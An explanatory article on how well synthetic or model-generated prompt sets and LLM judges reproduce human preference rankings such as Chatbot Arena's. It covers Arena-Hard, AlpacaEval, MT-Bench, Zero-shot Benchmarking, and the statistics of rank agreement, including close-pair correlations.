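# Do synthetic prompt sets rank language models the way people do?

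## What is a synthetic prompt set, and what human ranking is it checked against?

A synthetic prompt set is a collection of prompts for testing language models, written by another language model or generated by a program from templates. Developers use such sets to rank models quickly and without human readers. Every model under test answers the same prompts, another model grades the answers, and a formula turns the grades into a ranking. People can also rank models by reading answers and voting for the ones they prefer. To check whether the two rankings agree, researchers mostly use Chatbot Arena (called Arena since 2026), a public website where visitors vote between the answers of two unnamed models.

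Suppose a company is choosing between model A and model B for a customer chatbot. The chatbot has not launched yet, so the company has no customer questions to test with. The team asks a third model to write 500 test prompts, collects answers from A and B, and asks the third model which answer is better each time. A wins 290 comparisons, or 58%. The team needs to know whether its customers would also prefer A. In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) turned this approach into a general method. A developer writes one instruction for producing the test data and one for grading, and language models then produce the data and grade the answers. They built such benchmarks for general abilities in English, Chinese, French and Korean, for translation, and for tasks that involve images.

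For any question x, write u(x) for the chance that a customer prefers A's answer to B's, and j(x) for the chance that the third model does. Customers as a body prefer A when u(x), averaged over the questions they really ask, is above one half. The team has measured something else, the average of j(x) over the questions the third model wrote. Its order is right when the two averages lie on the same side of one half:

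$$\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{customers}}[u(x)]-\tfrac12\right)\left(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{generated}}[j(x)]-\tfrac12\right)>0$$

The generated questions can be quite unlike real ones and still give the right ranking, as long as A is the better model on both. The ranking can be wrong when the models have different strengths. If A writes better essays, B follows a refund policy more carefully, and the third model generates requests for essays while customers ask for refunds, even a flawless judge will pick A, which is the wrong model for those customers.

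The judge can also make many mistakes and still rank the models correctly, provided it errs equally often whichever model customers prefer. If customers prefer A on 60% of questions and the judge agrees with them 80% of the time in either case, A wins 56% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2). A's lead is narrower, but the order is right. A judge that is always right when customers prefer B, but wrong 20% of the time when they prefer A, agrees with customers on 88% of questions. Yet A wins only 48% of its comparisons, so it ranks B first.

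Chance is unlikely to explain A's lead in this example, because over 500 comparisons it moves a result of 58% by about four points either way. But that margin covers only the luck of which questions the third model wrote, and it would be just as narrow if every question and verdict were biased towards A.

### Where the prompts come from

Benchmarks get their prompts in five main ways. The examples below are invented.

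| Kind of prompt | Who supplies the words | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generated prompt | A language model, on request | "Draft a polite email asking a neighbour to trim a hedge." |
| Template prompt | A person writes the frame, a program fills the slots | "Explain [photosynthesis] to [a ten-year-old] in exactly [three] sentences." |
| Question generated from a document | A language model with a text in front of it | From a warranty: "Is water damage covered after the first year?" |
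| Filtered real-user prompt | A chatbot user, whose prompt then survives a selection | "why does my pandas merge give me duplicate rows" |
| Expert-written prompt | A specialist, for the test | A chemist's multiple-choice question about the product of a reaction |

A prompt set is synthetic if a model wrote the prompts, with or without a source document, or if they were made by filling in a template. The model that writes the prompts is called the generator. A source document gives the generator less freedom, because the text fixes the subject and usually the right answer. A template allows even less, because its author decides exactly what varies, but the result is hundreds of sentences with the same structure.

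Filtered real-user prompts are a mixed case because users write them, but a language model may select which ones to keep based on how it rates their quality. Expert-written prompts need no model at any point, but they are expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of the 500 multiple-choice questions in GPQA, a test built on the work of domain experts, at more than $120,000.

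### The four parts of an automatic ranking

An automatic ranking needs a set of prompts and a grading method. The grading method consists of the judge (the language model that grades the answers), the form of its verdict (a score for each answer, or a comparison of two), and the rule that combines the verdicts into a ranking.

An early test shows how much the form of the verdicts and the rule for combining them can affect the result. In March 2023 LMSYS, a group of university researchers, released a chatbot called Vicuna and compared it with four others. According to *Vicuna* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the questions, and the team selected ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities). GPT-4 then read two chatbots' answers side by side and scored each out of 10, and LMSYS added up the scores over all 80 questions. Vicuna's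 total was 638, or 92% of ChatGPT's 693, and LMSYS put 90% in the title of its post. But in the same verdicts, GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as good as ChatGPT's or better on only 45% of the questions.

The form of the verdict also affected the results. Vicuna's total was 704 when GPT-4 read its answers next to those of the weaker chatbot Alpaca, 694 next to LLaMA's, 655.5 next to Google's Bard's and 638 next to ChatGPT's. Although GPT-4 gave each answer a score out of 10, the scores partly reflected which model Vicuna was compared with. LMSYS itself called the evaluation non-scientific and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging code and mathematics.

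Later benchmarks changed the grading method. In Arena-Hard, which LMSYS released in April 2024, the judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, GPT-4-0314, and chooses one of five labels from "much better" to "much worse". *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* explains that a large loss therefore lowers a model's score more than a narrow one, which helped to separate the models. The judge compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order, because judges can favour an answer for its position. With 500 prompts, that gives 1,000 verdicts per model.

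*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared the verdicts of strong models acting as judges with those of 58 human experts and thousands of Arena visitors. The judge models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. Much of the later use of models as judges relies on this finding. However, it covers only individual verdicts and doesn't show which of the ranked models benefit from the disagreements.

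### From the Vicuna questions to Arena-Hard

GPT-4 wrote the Vicuna questions, so they were a fully synthetic prompt set. LMSYS soon replaced them with MT-Bench. By June 2023, LMSYS had run Chatbot Arena for two months, and it sorted the visitors' prompts into eight categories, including writing, extraction, reasoning and mathematics. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), the team then wrote ten questions of its own in each category, each with a follow-up, for a total of 160 prompts. AlpacaEval, from the same year, uses a simplified version of the evaluation set from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. The package description *alpaca eval* on PyPI defines AlpacaEval's score as the fraction of prompts on which a strong judge prefers a model's answer to that of a reference model. Li and colleagues class the prompts of both MT-Bench and AlpacaEval as manually curated.

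Li and colleagues built Arena-Hard from real users' prompts. They began with 200,000 from Chatbot Arena, removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, domain knowledge and problem-solving, and gave it one point for each it found. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The current version, 2.0, has 500 new hard prompts and 250 for creative writing, and uses GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges, according to the repository summary *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* on SourcePulse.

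Only the oldest of these four sets consists of generated prompts. Li and colleagues report the best-known success in the field, a 98.6% correlation between Arena-Hard and human preference rankings, but Arena-Hard uses filtered prompts from real users, taken from the same website as the human votes. The result is good evidence that a language model can stand in for human graders, but very little evidence about whether one can stand in for the people who ask the questions.

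### How Arena turns votes into scores

A visitor to Arena types a prompt, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models they were, after which Arena draws a new pair. This is the procedure on the current help page, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, and it has changed little since Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) described it in *Chatbot Arena*. They preset no prompts so that visitors would write their own. In their version, undecided visitors could keep chatting, or press "tie" or "both are bad".

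By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. Arena now counts over 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly users.

Arena excludes votes cast after the models' names are revealed, according to its *FAQ*. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists further filters that remove conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes), thin out prompts that very many people submit (around 10%), and drop users whose voting looks arbitrary. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, to appear on the leaderboard.

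Raw win rates would be unfair as a ranking, because some models meet stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each contestant a single strength score. Chiang and colleagues write ξ for the score, and the chance that model m beats model m′ is

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

Only the difference between two scores matters, so adding the same amount to all of them changes nothing. A program chooses the scores that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each vote adds minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual winner. Each vote on a pair that Arena has shown often gets less weight, so that a popular match-up doesn't dominate the result. LMArena has released the code publicly in a package called *Arena-Rank*.

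The formula therefore also gives predictions for pairs that were never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the formula gives A a 69% chance against C. It cannot represent circular preferences, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

Arena does not print ξ directly. It converts the scores to the Elo scale familiar from chess, as the course notes *lm arena* mention. On that scale a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the formula becomes

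$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(\text{score}_m-\text{score}_{m'})/400}}$$

On the text leaderboard for 16 to 22 November 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 printed in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1503. With a gap of 24 points, the leader's expected win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−24/400)), or about 0.534. So when a visitor compares the two and picks a winner, Gemini 4 Carbon should win about 53 times in 100.

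That is close to a coin toss, as are many other matchups on the board. GLM 5.3, in thirtieth place with 1482 points, should beat the leader about 44% of the time. Places seven to ten are within two points of each other, which is less than the margin of error on any of them. The margins shrink slowly as votes come in. Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,262 votes, has a margin of 10 points either way, and Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,188, has a margin of 3. The team with 500 generated prompts would be worse off. If its judge voted just as Arena's visitors do, its margin would be more than four percentage points, too wide to reliably distinguish a true win rate of 53.4% from an even split. The team would need roughly 800 comparisons to bring the margin down to the size of the lead.

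Arena also corrects the scores for things that sway votes and have little to do with the substance of an answer. The method is to add a term to the exponent:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\xi_m-\xi_{m'}+\beta z)}}$$

Here z measures some difference between the two answers, such as in length, and the program estimates β, how strongly that difference influences voters, together with the scores. LMSYS (2024) introduced this method as "style control" and adjusted for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. The gap between two models' controlled scores then gives the probability that one beats the other when their answers are alike in these respects.

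Arena added two more terms in May 2026, when it began to count votes from direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model. It had started to turn 10% of these chats into battles between two random models. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The new votes also shifted the mix of prompts towards longer, harder questions and more coding.

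Besides its overall ranking, Arena has separate rankings for particular occupations, for images and documents, and for "expert" prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. Anyone who checks a benchmark has to choose one of these rankings, on one date, as the human reference. Li and colleagues used the English-only ranking of 13 April 2024 for most of their comparisons, limited to the top twenty models that AlpacaEval had also scored.

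## How is agreement with a human ranking measured?

Researchers usually measure agreement between a benchmark's ranking and the human reference ranking with a single number, most often Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau. Both equal 1 when the rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and both tend to be near 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Some papers report them as percentages, so a "correlation of 91%" often means a rho of 0.91.

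### Rho, tau and pairwise accuracy

Spearman's rho depends on how far each model's position differs between the two rankings. With n models, and dᵢ for the difference between model i's two positions, the formula for rankings without ties is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Kendall's tau compares the rankings one pair of models at a time. Among n models there are N = n(n−1)/2 pairs. If the two rankings order C of these pairs alike and D of them differently, then

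$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{N}$$

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in the same order, C/N. Without ties, D equals N − C, so tau equals 2C/N − 1, and therefore

$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{C}{N} = \frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* that the two measures carry the same information. Pairwise accuracy is easier to interpret because random guessing would score 50% on average.

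Suppose six models come in three pairs of near equals, with Arena scores of 1500 and 1495, 1400 and 1395, and 1300 and 1295. A benchmark puts the three pairs in the right order but swaps the two models within each, so it ranks them 2, 1, 4, 3, 6, 5. Every model is one place off, so the squared differences add up to 6 and rho is 1 − 36/210, or 0.83. Three of the 15 possible pairs are in the wrong order, which gives a tau of 0.6 and a pairwise accuracy of 0.8. The benchmark gets every close pair wrong, but a developer who saw the rho of 0.83 might well trust it to choose between two similar models.

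Mistakes of this kind have an especially small effect on rho. If another benchmark moves the fourth model to first place and leaves the rest in order, it also gets three pairs wrong, so its tau is 0.6 too. But its rho is only 0.66, because one model is three places off and the formula squares the differences in rank.

Rho is similarly lenient in real comparisons. In Li and colleagues' test of 20 models, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench had similar rhos, 93.2% and 89.9%, but their taus were 80.0% and 64.2%. This means that Arena-Hard put 19 of the 190 pairs of models in the wrong order, and MT-Bench put 34.

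Ties complicate the formulas. A common variant, tau-b, which Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, use, is

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T)(C+D+U)}}$$

where T counts the pairs tied only in the benchmark and U those tied only in the human ranking. The simple link to pairwise accuracy then no longer holds. *Ties Matter* (2023) proposes a pairwise accuracy that also counts a pair as correct when the automatic score rightly predicts a tie.

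### Allowing for margins of error

Neither rho nor tau accounts for how certain the scores are. A half-point lead counts as much as a thirty-point lead, even if the half point is well within the margin of error. LMSYS introduced two measures with Arena-Hard to address this. Both use a 95% confidence interval for each model's score, which the team estimated by redrawing the verdicts at random 100 times and recomputing the scores each time.

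Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It uses no human data, so a benchmark could have perfect separability and still rank the models in the reverse of the human order.

Agreement with confidence intervals brings in the human ranking. LMSYS took the pairs that Arena separates with confidence and gave the benchmark +1 if it confidently put the pair in the same order, −1 if it confidently put it in the opposite order, and 0 if it could not separate the two models. The average over the pairs is the agreement. These were the results in April 2024, for the 20 models that the three benchmarks had in common:

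| Measure | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 91.3% | 90.8% | 94.1% |
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

MT-Bench has a rho of 91.3% but an agreement of only 26.1%. (The post's running text gives the agreement as 22.6%, which is the separability.) The agreement is low because MT-Bench's margins of error are wide, not because it ordered most pairs wrongly. It separated about 43 of the 190 pairs, while Arena separated 163, or 85.8%. An agreement of 26.1% over 163 pairs is also about 43, so MT-Bench must have put nearly every pair it separated in the right order. It has only 160 prompts, and a longer test of the same kind would have had higher agreement without ranking the models any differently.

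The test for separation is also strict. If two independent scores have equal margins of error, their intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by twice that margin, but a difference of about 1.4 times the margin is already significant at the usual 95% level.

Li and colleagues later defined agreement slightly differently, as an average over all pairs of models, where a pair scores 0 if either the benchmark or Arena cannot separate the two. Arena separates no more than 85.8% of pairs, so no benchmark could score above that under this definition. But their table lists Arena-Hard at 90.9%, so the published figures seem to follow the earlier definition.

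The Brier score in the table's last row measures how well a benchmark predicts Arena's ranking of each pair of models. The benchmark's scores and their margins imply a probability p that the first model is better, and o is 1 if Arena ranks that model higher and 0 if not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all pairs, so lower is better. Predicting 50% every time would score 0.25, and a sample of 20,000 real Arena votes scored 0.08 against the full ranking. MT-Bench scored better than AlpacaEval, even though AlpacaEval had three times its agreement. MT-Bench was underconfident, and the Brier score penalizes a confident mistake much more than a prediction of 50%.

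Thompson and colleagues found another way to give partial credit, for metrics that score machine translations. For each pair of systems they computed a p-value from the human ratings, pʰ, and another from the metric, pᵐ. Values near 0 mean that the first system is clearly better, values near 1 that the second is, and 0.5 that the two look equal. Their soft pairwise accuracy is the average over all pairs of

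$$1-\left|p^h-p^m\right|$$

If people find two systems equal and the metric also shows no difference, the metric scores 1. If the metric strongly favours either system, with a p-value of 0.01, it scores 0.51. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would be 1 or 0 here, depending on which way a practically meaningless difference in human ratings happened to fall.

Ordinary pairwise accuracy is also coarse. With N pairs of systems, it can take only N + 1 values, and in practice it takes far fewer. In a 2022 English–German comparison of 14 systems, 21 metrics received only 11 distinct scores, and five metrics tied on one of them. Soft pairwise accuracy gave all 21 metrics different scores. The organisers of the annual WMT metrics competition adopted it as their official system-level measure in 2024.

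Reporting errors and missing conclusions separately can also help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges grade the same answers that people had voted on in 4,000 Arena battles between nine models. The human votes showed a significant lead in 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a significant conclusion on all 23, and 22 of them matched the human one. Claude Opus 5.5 reached one on 17 pairs, of which 15 matched, and GPT-6 Luna on 14, of which only seven matched. LMSYS's formula would turn these results into agreements of 91%, 57% and 0%. A reader couldn't tell from the 57% alone that Opus was mostly right when it reached a conclusion, and that its main weakness was the six pairs it left open.

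### When the models are close

The close-pair correlation comes from research on automatic summaries. Deutsch and colleagues noticed that researchers checked their metrics on systems of very different quality, but used them to compare systems of nearly the same quality. In the papers they surveyed, the average reported improvement was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, a score based on the words a summary shares with one written by a person. So they calculated tau only for pairs of systems with similar automatic scores. On pairs less than 0.5 ROUGE points apart, the correlation with human judgments was close to zero.

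Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, did the same for eight automatic benchmarks of language models, with Chatbot Arena as the human reference. They calculated tau first over all pairs of models, then only over pairs whose benchmark scores differed by less than a set margin. As the margin, they took the size of a typical improvement in recent papers, which was 2 points for most benchmarks and 0.5 for MT-Bench, where answers are scored out of 10. Agreement with human rankings matters in practice because, by their count, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization (training a model on comparisons between answers) report AlpacaEval results and no other evaluation.

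The table below gives their results. Its last column converts the close-pair tau into pairwise accuracy, ignoring ties.

| Benchmark | Tau, all pairs | Margin in points | Tau, close pairs | Close pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 | 60% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 | 66% |
| AlpacaEval 1.0 | 0.583 | 2 | −0.140 | 43% |
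| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 | 60% |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 | 0.384 | 69% |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 | 54% |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 | 67% |

For the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, tau falls from 0.869 to 0.196, which means that when the benchmark puts one model less than 2 points ahead of another, people agree about six times in ten. With a margin of 10 points, its tau recovers to 0.730, while Arena-Hard's reaches only 0.470. These figures do not show which benchmark is best at telling similar models apart, because a one-point difference does not mean the same thing on every benchmark. MT-Bench's tau is 0.746 with a margin of 2 points, for example, but that margin is a fifth of its whole scale.

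WildBench, which uses 1,024 prompts from real users, had too few close pairs for the main table. Its tau was 0.824 overall and 0.440 on pairs less than 10 points apart.

Part of this fall is unavoidable, because Xu and colleagues pick the pairs by the benchmark's own score gap. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so chance in the choice of prompts can move a win rate by roughly three points either way. A gap of less than 2 points is therefore weak evidence of which model is really ahead, even if the judge and the prompts are excellent. Some of these pairs may also be near-ties among people, in which case neither order is clearly right.

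A low close-pair correlation doesn't distinguish errors over trivial differences from large differences that the benchmark barely detected. The appendix to *The Progress Illusion* contains an example of each. AlpacaEval put DBRX 0.2 points ahead of Mixtral 8x7B, while Arena put Mixtral 11 points ahead. This pair counts as an error, but an 11-point lead on Arena means that people prefer Mixtral's answers only about 52% of the time. Qwen2 72B and Yi 34B were also 0.2 points apart on AlpacaEval, but they were 76 points apart on Arena, which corresponds to a win rate of 61%. This pair counts as a success because AlpacaEval ranked the two models in the right order, even though its scores barely separated them.

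Choosing pairs by their benchmark gap is still useful for a developer who has just measured an improvement of 2 points. The developer knows the benchmark gap but not the human one, and the close-pair correlation shows how far to trust the result. Choosing pairs by the gap in human votes would instead test whether a benchmark can detect differences that matter to people.

In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) group pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the reference, though their reference is a full benchmark and not a human ranking. They measured how often a small sample of a benchmark's questions orders two models as the full set does, and looked for the smallest gap on the full set at which the sample is right at least 80% of the time. With 10 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, no method of choosing the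 questions correctly ordered models 2 points apart more than 65% of the time. With 500 questions, even a random sample was right over 90% of the time. Plotting agreement against the gap in Arena scores in the same way would be more informative to a developer than a single correlation.

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs deserve less weight than researchers tend to give them. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that one contestant beats another equal the gap between their strengths. A reversed verdict is strong evidence that the judge has made a mistake when the gap is large, but it barely contradicts the model when the gap is small, and errors on such close pairs tend to average out over many comparisons.

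They tested this with simulated judges that all agreed with people on 60% of verdicts and differed only in where their errors fell. Judges that erred mostly on pairs far apart in the ranking produced clearly worse rankings. They then had six real models judge school texts and student essays that people had already rated. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs when the order of the texts was reversed, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings matched the human one almost equally well, with rhos of 0.68 and 0.69.

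Brocai and Becker's argument is convincing for recovering a whole ranking from many verdicts. But a benchmark's success on pairs of models that are far apart in the ranking doesn't help a team choose between two good candidates. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more on leaderboards where the best models perform similarly, as they now do on Arena.

### Comparing every model with the same opponent

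AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a single baseline model, and Xu and colleagues tested how much this choice worsens a ranking even when the judges are people. They took 55,000 published Arena votes on 64 models. For each of the ten models with the most votes, they kept only the votes on battles that included it and ranked the other models by how often they beat it. They compared each ranking with Arena's Bradley-Terry ranking.

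Tau was highest, at 0.58, with Claude Instant 1 as the baseline, and lowest, at 0.40, with GPT-4-1106-preview, the official baseline of AlpacaEval 2.0.

Some of this comes from a shortage of votes. GPT-4-1106-preview had 7,387 battles, and if they were spread evenly over 63 opponents, each win rate would rest on fewer than 120 votes and have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. But it had more votes than any of the other nine baselines and still did worst, so its strength probably matters too. When a baseline beats nearly every model, the weaker models all have win rates near zero and are hard to tell apart. Consistent with this, GPT-4-1106-preview was the best of the ten baselines at ranking the top quarter of the models and did worse on the rest.

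The researchers then tried 20 baselines on 46 models in AlpacaEval itself, where a language model is the judge. The average tau over all pairs stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, whether the baseline came from the top, middle or bottom of the Arena ranking. On pairs less than 2 points apart, it was between −0.01 and 0.14, so none of these baselines made AlpacaEval reliable for close pairs.

WildBench averages the results from three baselines of different strength. On pairs of models less than 2 points apart, the average had a tau of 0.455, while the baselines on their own had −0.333, 0.000 and −0.429. This is weak evidence for using several baselines, because the scores in the appendix show that only 11 pairs among WildBench's 21 models are that close. The average ordered eight of them correctly, and one more correct pair would have raised its tau to 0.636.

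Three baselines also require three times as many verdicts. When Xu and colleagues gave AlpacaEval several baselines but drew one at random for each prompt, to keep the total number of verdicts the same, the close-pair tau stayed below 0.1.

### Which models are in the comparison

Adding models that are easy to rank raises every one of these correlations. Take the benchmark from the six-model example and extend the list downwards with more pairs of near equals, always with the two models in each pair swapped:

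| Models | Wrong pairs | Rho | Tau | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 of 15 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 80% |
| 12 | 6 of 66 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 91% |
| 20 | 10 of 190 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 95% |

The benchmark has not improved and still gets every close pair wrong. But as the list grows, the number of far pairs increases much faster than the number of close ones, so the errors make up a smaller share of all pairs.

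In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) measured how the choice of models affects the correlation between existing benchmarks. They compared randomly drawn sets of models with sets of models ranked next to each other, such as those in places three to seven. For sets of the same size, the models ranked next to each other always gave a lower correlation on average, and the difference grew as the sets got smaller. Two benchmarks almost never had the same top three models in the same order.

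Small sets of models also make the result erratic. Depending on which models Perlitz and colleagues included, the tau between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. For the smallest sets, the standard deviation of tau approached 0.25, so a benchmark's developers could get a high or low figure just by choosing different models.

Han and Kim compared five judges' rankings of nine models with a human ranking. Two judges' rankings had a tau of 0.889, two had 0.667, and GPT-6 Luna's had 0.167. Nine models make 36 pairs, so the first two judges each put two pairs in a different order from the human ranking, the next two each put six, and Luna put 15. With so few pairs, a difference of four pairs is enough to lower tau from 0.889 to 0.667.

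Han and Kim also simulated judges that disagreed with people as often as the real ones did, but at random. Every real judge's tau fell within the range the simulation produced. Nine models are therefore too few to tell from tau whether a judge's errors are random or systematically favour certain models. Only the systematic errors would persist if the judge graded more answers.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend choosing at least ten models at random from the whole range of quality, and also reporting the correlation for sets of models with neighbouring ranks. Random choice makes the results steadier, but it also ensures that the set contains many pairs that are easy to rank because the models differ widely in quality. For someone choosing between similar models, the correlation among neighbouring models is the one that matters.

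They also warn against fixed thresholds. Some studies call agreement high from 0.7 and others from 0.8, and some apply the same threshold to tau and to Pearson's correlation, which compares scores rather than positions. In their data, Pearson's correlation was about 0.2 higher than tau for the same two benchmarks. They suggest comparing a new benchmark's correlation with the correlations that other benchmarks reach against the same reference. The new benchmark passes if its correlation is no more than one standard deviation below the average for the other benchmarks. Their software package, BenchBench, carries out these steps.

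### Which ranking serves as the reference

A benchmark can agree well with one respected reference and poorly with another. For 20 randomly chosen models, Perlitz and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2.0 had a tau of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench. Chatbot Arena's tau was 0.87 with MT-Bench and 0.36 with Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined several tests with fixed answers.

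Their remedy is to average the models' win rates over all suitable benchmarks and use the result as the reference. Together with their advice on choosing models and thresholds, this cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10. But even a stable average over benchmarks is a poor substitute for human votes when measuring what people prefer. Strong models tend to do well on most tests, so two benchmarks can agree closely without measuring the same thing.

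Benchmarks can also agree because they share a grading method. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that sharing a judge model predicts similar results better than testing the same concept does. A new judge-graded benchmark could therefore match an average of older ones largely because their judges favor the same kinds of answers.

Human rankings differ among themselves too. Deutsch and colleagues found that two human rankings of the same summarization systems, from different random samples of documents, matched each other only with a tau of about 0.80 to 0.85. On Arena, the choice of votes and the correction for style can even change which benchmark comes out ahead. Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks with Arena's general English ranking, and then with a ranking from hard English prompts only, corrected for style:

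| Benchmark | Tau, general English ranking | Tau, hard prompts with style control |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.779 | 0.705 |
| MT-Bench | 0.642 | 0.779 |

AlpacaEval is well ahead of MT-Bench in the first column and behind it in the second, although neither benchmark changed. Arena-Hard's well-known correlation of 98.6% is also with the second reference, and Li and colleagues reached it only after correcting Arena-Hard's own scores for style as well. The tau for that comparison is 0.937, meaning 6 of the 190 model pairs were in the wrong order. Against the general English ranking, and without the correction, 19 pairs were in the wrong order.

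## How closely do fully generated prompt sets reproduce human rankings?

In the most detailed English test, fully generated prompts put 86% of model pairs in the same order as Arena's visitors did. *Zero-shot Benchmarking* reports this result for 22 models, with a language model writing every prompt and grading every answer. Guessing would give 50%, but most pairs were easy to order because the models differed widely in quality. Of the 21 pairs of models next to each other in Arena's ranking, the generated set ordered only 12 the same way Arena did.

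### How Zero-shot Benchmarking builds a test

The developer writes one instruction for the generator, with slots for topic, subtopic, difficulty, style, length, the kind of person asking and how well they write. A program fills the slots, and the generator composes a prompt to match. These prompts share no fixed wording, unlike template prompts. Difficulty ranges from "easy" to "arguably impossible to answer", and the 18 styles include "poetic" and "rushed". The slots allow 9,832,320 combinations.

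Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 500 prompts for each language, and they vary widely. One asks how electric vehicles are disrupting carmakers' supply chains and which car technologies may be obsolete by 2030. Another imitates a bored child in Sydney at three in the morning who wants to go somewhere free with candy, music and rollercoasters before the parents wake up. But the prompts cover only what was drawn for their slots. Software development, for example, was on the list of subtopics but was not drawn for any of the 500 prompts.

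Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the judge. It scored each answer separately from 1 ("inadequate") to 6 ("outstanding") for accuracy, completeness, clarity, relevance, evidence and balance. Its instructions included a warning that a long answer is not necessarily a good one and a rule that any answer in the wrong language must score 1. Models were ranked by their average score over the 500 prompts. The English prompts cost about $5 to generate, compared with $500 for Arena-Hard by the team's estimate.

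For images, the generator received a random picture from an existing collection and wrote a question about it, with no slots to fill. For translation, it wrote a short text on a given topic in a given style, along with a reference translation.

### Results in four languages, on images and in translation

The human reference ranking was Arena's ranking for the language in question, or its vision ranking for the image questions. For comparison, the team combined results from existing benchmarks with fixed answers, such as MMLU-Pro and GPQA in English. They did this both by averaging each model's scores, which is the usual method, and by using a Borda count, which averages each model's rank across the benchmarks so that a benchmark with widely spread scores cannot dominate. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of each approach.

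| Task | Models | Generated set | Existing benchmarks, average score | Existing benchmarks, average position | Best single benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22 | 85.7% | 82.7% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
| Chinese | 22 | 83.5% | 82.7% | 85.3% | 82.7% |
| French | 12 | 84.8% | 75.8% | 72.7% | 75.8% |
| Korean | 13 | 84.6% | 79.5% | 82.1% | 87.2% |
| Images (English) | 12 | 84.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 86.4% |

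The generated set beat the average score on every task, but the average position did better than the generated set in English and Chinese. In English, the generated set ordered 198 of the 231 pairs correctly, compared with 191 for the average score and 205 for the average position. So a developer who already has results from several English benchmarks could get a slightly better match by averaging the models' positions on them.

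The last column is a demanding comparison, since the best-matching benchmark can't be known until the human ranking is available. On images, one existing test, MMMU, beat the generated set by one pair out of 66. The Korean figure in that column is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists no Korean benchmark above 79.5%.

French shows the largest gain, six pairs out of 66 over the average benchmark score, but the existing French benchmarks were weak. They were French versions of four English tests, and one of them, HellaSwag, reached only 59% agreement on its own. Generated prompts are also most useful where benchmarks are weak, since many languages and specialist tasks have no good benchmark at all.

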